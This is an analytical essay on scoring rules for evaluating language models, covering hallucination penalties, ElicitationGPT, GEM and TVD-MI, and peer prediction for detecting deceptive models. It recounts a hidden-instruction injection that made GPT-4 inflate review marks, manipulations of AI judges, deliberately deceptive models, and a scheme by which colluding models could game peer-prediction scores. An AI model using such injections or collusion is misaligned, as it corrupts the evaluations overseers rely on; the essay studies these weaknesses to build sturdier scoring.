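Most benchmarks don't ask for a confidence. They give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this marking helps explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. According to the 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, well-known tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

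The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the terms in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then expects:

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. Answering with a probability of 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while answering with a probability of 0.6 loses 0.6. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but a model would then gain by answering whenever its chance of being right was above two-thirds.)

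Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Another answers only 55 and gets 50 right. The table shows how the threshold changes their ranking.

| Marking | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Answers 55 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 35 |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 5 |

Each threshold t reveals only whether the model's confidence is above t. Tan and colleagues show that a weighted average over all thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence that meets their conditions. If the weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t), a correct answer with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c². This equals the reward of correctness plus one Brier term. Benchmark designers could therefore ask for a confidence once and score it this way, instead of repeating each question with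 different thresholds.

Choosing t is difficult. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer would do, but this depends on the question, the application and the people using the model. A wrong film title and a wrong drug dose shouldn't carry the same penalty, yet a benchmark needs some common rule. The paper proposes stating the threshold openly, so that a model can adapt to whichever one applies. It compares unstated penalties to an exam where students don't know how much they will lose for a mistake.

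Heavy penalties also magnify the effect of marking errors. Suppose a benchmark wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. At t = 0.9, a model that is certain of its answer has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so it gains nothing by answering. A model that is never fully certain should say "I don't know" to every question. A high threshold therefore makes sense only where the marking is very reliable.

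*Beyond Binary Rewards* points out that rewarding abstention during training teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold. A model that learns to abstain on hard questions may also stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them. In the paper's test, a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer gave the same accuracy on HotpotQA as the Brier term, 62.1%, but a calibration error of 0.31 instead of 0.03. The comparison is somewhat unfair to abstention, because measuring the model's confidence required forbidding it to abstain.

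Tan and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 that base training rewards on the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed. There is less evidence that benchmarks are changing their scoring. According to the website Live in the Future, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 set a new accuracy record on that test, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90%. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much a model guesses, but a developer who cares only about ranking first for accuracy still has no reason to discourage guessing.

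## Scoring written reviews and model answers

A written review can show which step of a proof fails and why, so it is often more useful than a mark or a probability. It is also harder to score, because a scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, and two reviews that make the same point may have few words in common. An organiser could ask a language model to mark each review by comparing it with an expert's, but graders can then write whatever gets a high mark from the model. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, added a fake system instruction to a student's review of a classmate's homework, and GPT-4 gave the review full marks while writing that it didn't deserve them. Even when they warned GPT-4 about such tricks, an instruction that asked only for a slightly higher mark raised marks by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

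### Turning a review into verdicts on a rubric

Wu and Hartline's own method, ElicitationGPT, uses the language model only to read the reviews and scores them with a proper rule. The model first reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions for one assignment. It lists the points raised, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct, and records for each review whether the instructor agrees, disagrees or doesn't comment. The share of reviews in which the instructor agrees becomes the starting probability for that point. The model then records the student's verdicts on a submission in the same way, and the proper rule scores them against the instructor's verdicts on that submission. If the student doesn't mention a point, the rule treats this as a report of the starting probability.

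Suppose the instructor found the base case correct in 80% of submissions. The table shows the scores under a kinked rule with its corner at 0.8.

| Student's review | Score if the instructor says "correct" | Score if the instructor says "wrong" | Expected score without reading the homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The base case is correct" | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "The base case is wrong" | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
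| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As under the earlier kinked rules, students can raise their expected score only by reading the homework, and they gain most by finding the rarer mistake. (One formula in the paper swaps the two scores for wrong verdicts, apparently by accident. As printed, it would give 0.575 to a student who wrote "correct" without reading.)

If the model reads every text correctly, a student choosing what to write is in effect choosing a set of verdicts, so the proper rule makes honest writing the best choice. Wu and Hartline prove this for students who, on each point, know either the instructor's verdict or only the starting probability. A student who is only 90% sure that the base case is correct also does best by saying so.

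The student is still forecasting the instructor's review, which may miss things. When some instructor reviews praise a point and others criticise it, Wu and Hartline count an instructor's silence on it as approval. A student who finds a mistake that the instructor overlooked therefore scores 0.375 for reporting it and 0.625 for calling the base case correct. When the instructor says nothing, Lu and colleagues instead average the score over the starting probability. All three replies in the table then score 0.5, so the student loses nothing by mentioning the mistake.

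### When the model misreads

A student who hasn't opened the homework gains nothing on average if the model misreads their review. Whatever they write, including hidden instructions, the model turns it into some set of verdicts. The relevant instructor review is equally likely to be any of those for the assignment, so no fixed set of verdicts scores better on average than the starting probabilities. This argument holds only if the model processes the student's review without information about which instructor review it will be compared with. Otherwise, a student could write "copy the instructor's verdicts".

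Students who have done the reading get a weaker guarantee. Lu and colleagues state that honesty remains optimal as long as the model misreads a verdict less than half the time. This is true of the kinked rule in the table, because a right verdict scores as far above 0.5 as a wrong one scores below it, but it isn't true of every proper rule. Suppose the instructor approves of a step in only 10% of submissions, and a student knows that the step is wrong in the submission under review. If the model reads "wrong" as "correct" 20% of the time, reporting the mistake earns an average Brier score of 0.80, while saying nothing earns 0.99.

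Mistakes in listing the points do less to discourage honesty. If the model lists unimportant points, students still do best by giving honest verdicts on them, but the score no longer measures what the instructor cares about. One version of ElicitationGPT groups the points by topic and scores only the two topics with the most points, to avoid rewarding easy comments such as those on length.

Wu and Hartline tested that version on peer reviews from three courses, with 12 to 24 students in each. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the students matched their ranking by the instructor's marks for their written reviews, and by their overall course grades. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

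| Course | ElicitationGPT and instructor's marks | GPT-4 as judge and instructor's marks | ElicitationGPT and course grades | GPT-4 as judge and course grades | Instructor's marks and course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In the two algorithms courses, GPT-4 followed the instructor's marks more closely when it simply graded the reviews. ElicitationGPT followed course grades more closely in all three courses, which Wu and Hartline take as a sign that its scores are less noisy than the instructor's. With so few students, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The version in the table was also the most consistent of four, and the others had correlations as low as 0.23. The method also needs a capable language model.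 With GPT-3.5, the correlations with the instructor's marks in the algorithms courses fell to 0.18 and 0.11, mainly because it listed the points badly.

### Fitting a proper rule to human marks

Many proper rules could score the same verdicts, so Lu and colleagues look for the one closest to the instructor's marks. Each point has six possible scores, one for each combination of the student's verdict (agree, disagree or silent) and the instructor's (agree or disagree). A program chooses all these scores to minimise the average squared difference between a review's total and its mark, under three conditions:

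- A student who knows the instructor's verdict can't do better than by stating it.
- A student who knows only the starting probability can't do better than by staying silent.
- The total stays between 0 and 1.

The problem is convex, so the program can find the best solution reliably.

On 22 assignments, with marks from 0 to 10, the fitted rules had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the average mark and 9.54 for the unfitted kinked rule. The correlation with the instructor's marks was 0.72 for the fitted rules and 0.29 for the kinked rule.

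These figures may overstate how well the method works. The data contain about 23 reviews per assignment, but a list of ten points gives the program 60 scores to adjust. The conditions limit how freely it can adjust them, but the main text describes no test on reviews left out of the fitting. Some of the improvement may also come from parts of the score that depend only on the instructor's verdict. For example, if instructors give higher marks to reviews of good homework, the program can match this by raising scores whenever the homework is good, which gives students no extra reason to review carefully.

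The fitted scores show which points matter to the instructor. In one assignment, the score depended strongly on students' verdicts about whether the algorithm's logic was correct and hardly at all on their verdicts about whether the submission was well structured. Students would therefore have little reason to comment on structure.

### Rewarding information shared with a reference

A rubric can only reward points that someone has listed. Other methods measure how much information a text provides about a reference text on the same item, such as a second reviewer's report. They extend the mutual-information scores used in peer prediction, where a grader earns more when their report helps to predict someone else's. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods.

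GEM, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2025, uses a language model that gives a probability for each successive word. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reference text. The model calculates it once with the candidate text in its prompt and once without, and the score is:

log p(reference given candidate) − log p(reference)

GEM measures how much reading the candidate improves a model's forecast of the reference. It takes the logarithmic score of the forecast made with the candidate and subtracts the score of the forecast made without it. If the candidate makes the reference 1,000 times as probable, the result is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the model's probabilities are right, the average over many items is Shannon's mutual information. A candidate can also make the reference more probable by sharing its style, so GEM first has a model rewrite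 the texts in a common style.

Robertson and Koyejo's TVD-MI needs only yes-or-no answers. A language model judges whether the candidate describes the same item as its own reference, then whether it describes the same item as a reference written for a different one. The candidate scores 1 for a "yes" followed by a "no", −1 for the reverse and 0 if both answers are the same. This scoring is the text version of subtracting agreement on different items. A review that says only "well written, but needs more experiments" could match almost any paper, so it gains nothing.

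The name stands for total variation distance, which here is half the sum of |p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)| over all pairs of texts. The average score reaches the true value only if the model outputs "yes" exactly when a pair occurs together more often than it would by chance. Mistakes can only lower the average score.

Xu and colleagues also test a version in which the model splits each reference into claims and checks whether the candidate supports each one. If the candidate supports six of ten claims in its own reference and one of ten in an unrelated reference, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

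### Why rewriting can't add information

Suppose someone polishes or pads a candidate text x to produce x′, without looking at the item or the reference again. On average, x′ can't share more information with the reference than x did. For Shannon's mutual information, this follows from the logarithmic rule being proper. Someone who has seen x makes their best forecast of the reference by reporting p(y | x), where y is the reference. They could instead rewrite x themselves, look only at the result and report p(y | x′). This is just another forecast they can make from x, so its expected score can't be higher:

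average of log p(y | x′) ≤ average of log p(y | x)

Subtracting the average of log p(y) from both sides gives the mutual information before and after rewriting.

The same holds for total variation. The probabilities after reading x′ are an average of the probabilities after reading each text that could have become x′, and averaging can't move them further from p(y). Suppose half the candidates raise the probability that the reference criticises an experiment from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other half lower it to 0.1. If a rewriter turns them all into the same polite paragraph, the probability after reading it is 0.5 and the information is lost. If the rewriter changes only the style, readers can still tell the two kinds apart, so no information is lost.

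The result concerns true mutual information, while an organiser has only an estimate. Write I(X) for the true value with the original texts and I(σ(X)) for the value after a rewrite σ. Let ε be the largest gap between the average estimated score and the true value, for the original texts and every rewrite under consideration. Then:

average score after rewriting ≤ I(σ(X)) + ε ≤ I(X) + ε ≤ average score before rewriting + 2ε

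The middle step is the result just proved, and the other two use the definition of ε. If the original texts average 0.50 and ε is 0.03, no rewrite can average more than 0.56.

However, ε has to cover every rewrite, including those designed to fool the estimating model. If one of them makes the model overstate the true value by 0.4, then ε is at least 0.4 and the limit in the example is at least 1.3, which is above the highest possible TVD-MI score. Tests are therefore needed to check whether an estimate is as accurate as the bound requires.

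### Testing the scores

Xu and colleagues ran such tests on seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. In the degradation tests, they made texts worse, for example by deleting every other sentence, reversing a review's verdict or replacing the text with one about another item. A score passed if it fell significantly. In the manipulation tests, they added filler, rephrased the text, or made its opinions more positive, negative, cautious or extreme. A score passed if it didn't rise significantly.

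They compared the information scores with AI judges that marked each text directly against the reference. The table's second column gives the lowest and highest correlations with human ratings across the four datasets that had suitable ratings.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
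| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Claim-by-claim TVD-MI | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The AI judges agreed best with people but were much easier to manipulate. The choice of model doesn't explain this, because Claude Haiku 4.5 both graded texts directly and answered the yes-or-no questions for both versions of TVD-MI. Of the 30 manipulations, 20 raised its marks when it graded directly, but none raised its scores in the matched-against-unmatched test.

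A noisy score can also pass the manipulation tests because it rarely changes significantly. Ordinary TVD-MI missed 15 of the 37 degradations, so its perfect record against manipulation is weak evidence that it resists manipulation. The claim-by-claim version's results are more convincing because it missed only three.

All three misses came from texts that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from limited information, such as a question or the opening of a news story. The AI judges often preferred these texts to the originals. On a set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them more than one standard deviation higher. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure, but a medical question may give a model enough information to write a better answer than the original. The result is more worrying for summaries, because a model that has read only the opening of a story can't know what the rest says.

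Reviews can share information without being accurate. As with swapped labels, true mutual information wouldn't change if every reviewer reversed their verdicts. The claim-by-claim score did fall when the researchers reversed verdicts in peer reviews, because a reversed review no longer supports the claims in the reference. But the score depends only on those claims, so adding invented ones to a candidate doesn't lower the score unless they contradict the reference.

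The manipulations also followed fixed instructions. A model trained to raise one of these scores could find other ways to do so, and Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for such methods.

### Models that predict one another

For hard questions, an organiser may have no trustworthy reference and no judge as capable as the models being tested. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the models' answers as references for each other. In each round, one model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model, the expert, predicts the target. The source earns:

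log p(target given source) − log p(target)

This is GEM's formula with the target as the reference. The expert earns the sum of the two logarithms instead of their difference. Both are logarithmic scores for its own forecasts, so it does best by stating honest probabilities. The participants take turns as source and target. The researchers give the expert both models' answers to three earlier questions to show how their answers are related.

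The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score them. Training the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using an AI judge's marks to choose the preferred answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

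Three of the four copies were honest, so the preferred answers probably came mostly from the undamaged model. The experiment therefore shows that a very weak expert can help restore accuracy that a model has lost, but not that the method can train a model to be more accurate than its peers.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert relies on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading source harms its forecasts more. They saw the same pattern with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

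Detecting deception is easier than recognising a correct answer. The next table shows the correlation between each score and whether the answer was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
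| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer-prediction scores than wrong ones. The largest judge had the best result in the table. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, and that averages over whole subjects look better. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest trying several experts on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best one, so the method still needs some known answers.

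### What the proof assumes about the models

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same expectations about how everyone will answer, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. A model with 135 million parameters is unlikely to share the expectations of one with 8 billion, so the proof doesn't explain their main result.

A second theorem allows expectations to differ, provided that participants and experts are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then nearly optimal if the number of each is at least:

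(16B/ε) × log(B/ε + A/δ)

Here ε is the most that a model can gain by deviating, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and A is the number of possible answers. B measures how informative one answer can be about another, plus how much the models' expectations differ. With B = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the organiser needs about 720 participants and 720 experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, one of the paper's own examples, the same values require nearly 800,000 of each. B would also be much larger than 1 for such text, because one long answer can make another far more probable. The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise the numbers further. The main experiment used only four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

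Both theorems also assume that each participant has a single private answer, which it can report or distort. Real models can write about anything, including features of the question that every model would notice. Graders who all report an essay's length exploit the same gap between this assumption and practice.

### Collusion and shared errors

The theorems consider one model deviating alone. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues vary how many of four Llama models they instruct to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models kept their advantage when two models were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

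Sharing the same instructions was enough to make these models' false answers predict each other, without any cooperation. Models that did cooperate could agree on eight stock paragraphs and choose one according to the first letter of the question. The expert could then tell from the source's paragraph which one the target had used. This could raise the source's score by as much as ln 8, or about 2.1, even though neither model had answered the question.

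Honest models can produce the same effect if they learned the same mistakes. Suppose the right answer to half of a set of questions is "yes", and several related models give identical answers, 20% of them wrong. Another model is wrong on only 5%, independently of the others. Two related models always agree, so their answers share 1 bit of information per question. The more accurate model agrees with a related one 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time, so their answers share only 0.22 bits per question, and the more accurate model gets the lowest score.

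Using different families of models may help. In one test, Qiu and colleagues used honest and deceptive versions of three models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, and weaker experts were again better at detecting deception. This result makes it less likely that the method just rewards similarity to an honest majority. But the test concerned deliberate deception, and models from different companies can still learn the same misconception from similar training data.

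Scores based on a written reference have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues assume that the candidate and the reference are independent once the item is fixed. If a reviewer drafts the reference with the same chatbot that produced the candidate, the two texts will share phrases and mistakes unrelated to the item's quality.

An organiser could give the expert a related model's answer before both forecasts. This is similar to the earlier method for catching copied labels, which groups items by a model's label. In the example above, two related models would then score zero for predicting each other. The careful model would also score zero, because the expert would already know every answer it was trying to predict.

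Gold items can at least reveal the problem. On questions with four options, two models that pick wrong options independently and evenly will choose the same one in a third of the cases where both are wrong. If they match much more often than that, some of their reward for predicting each other comes from making the same mistakes.
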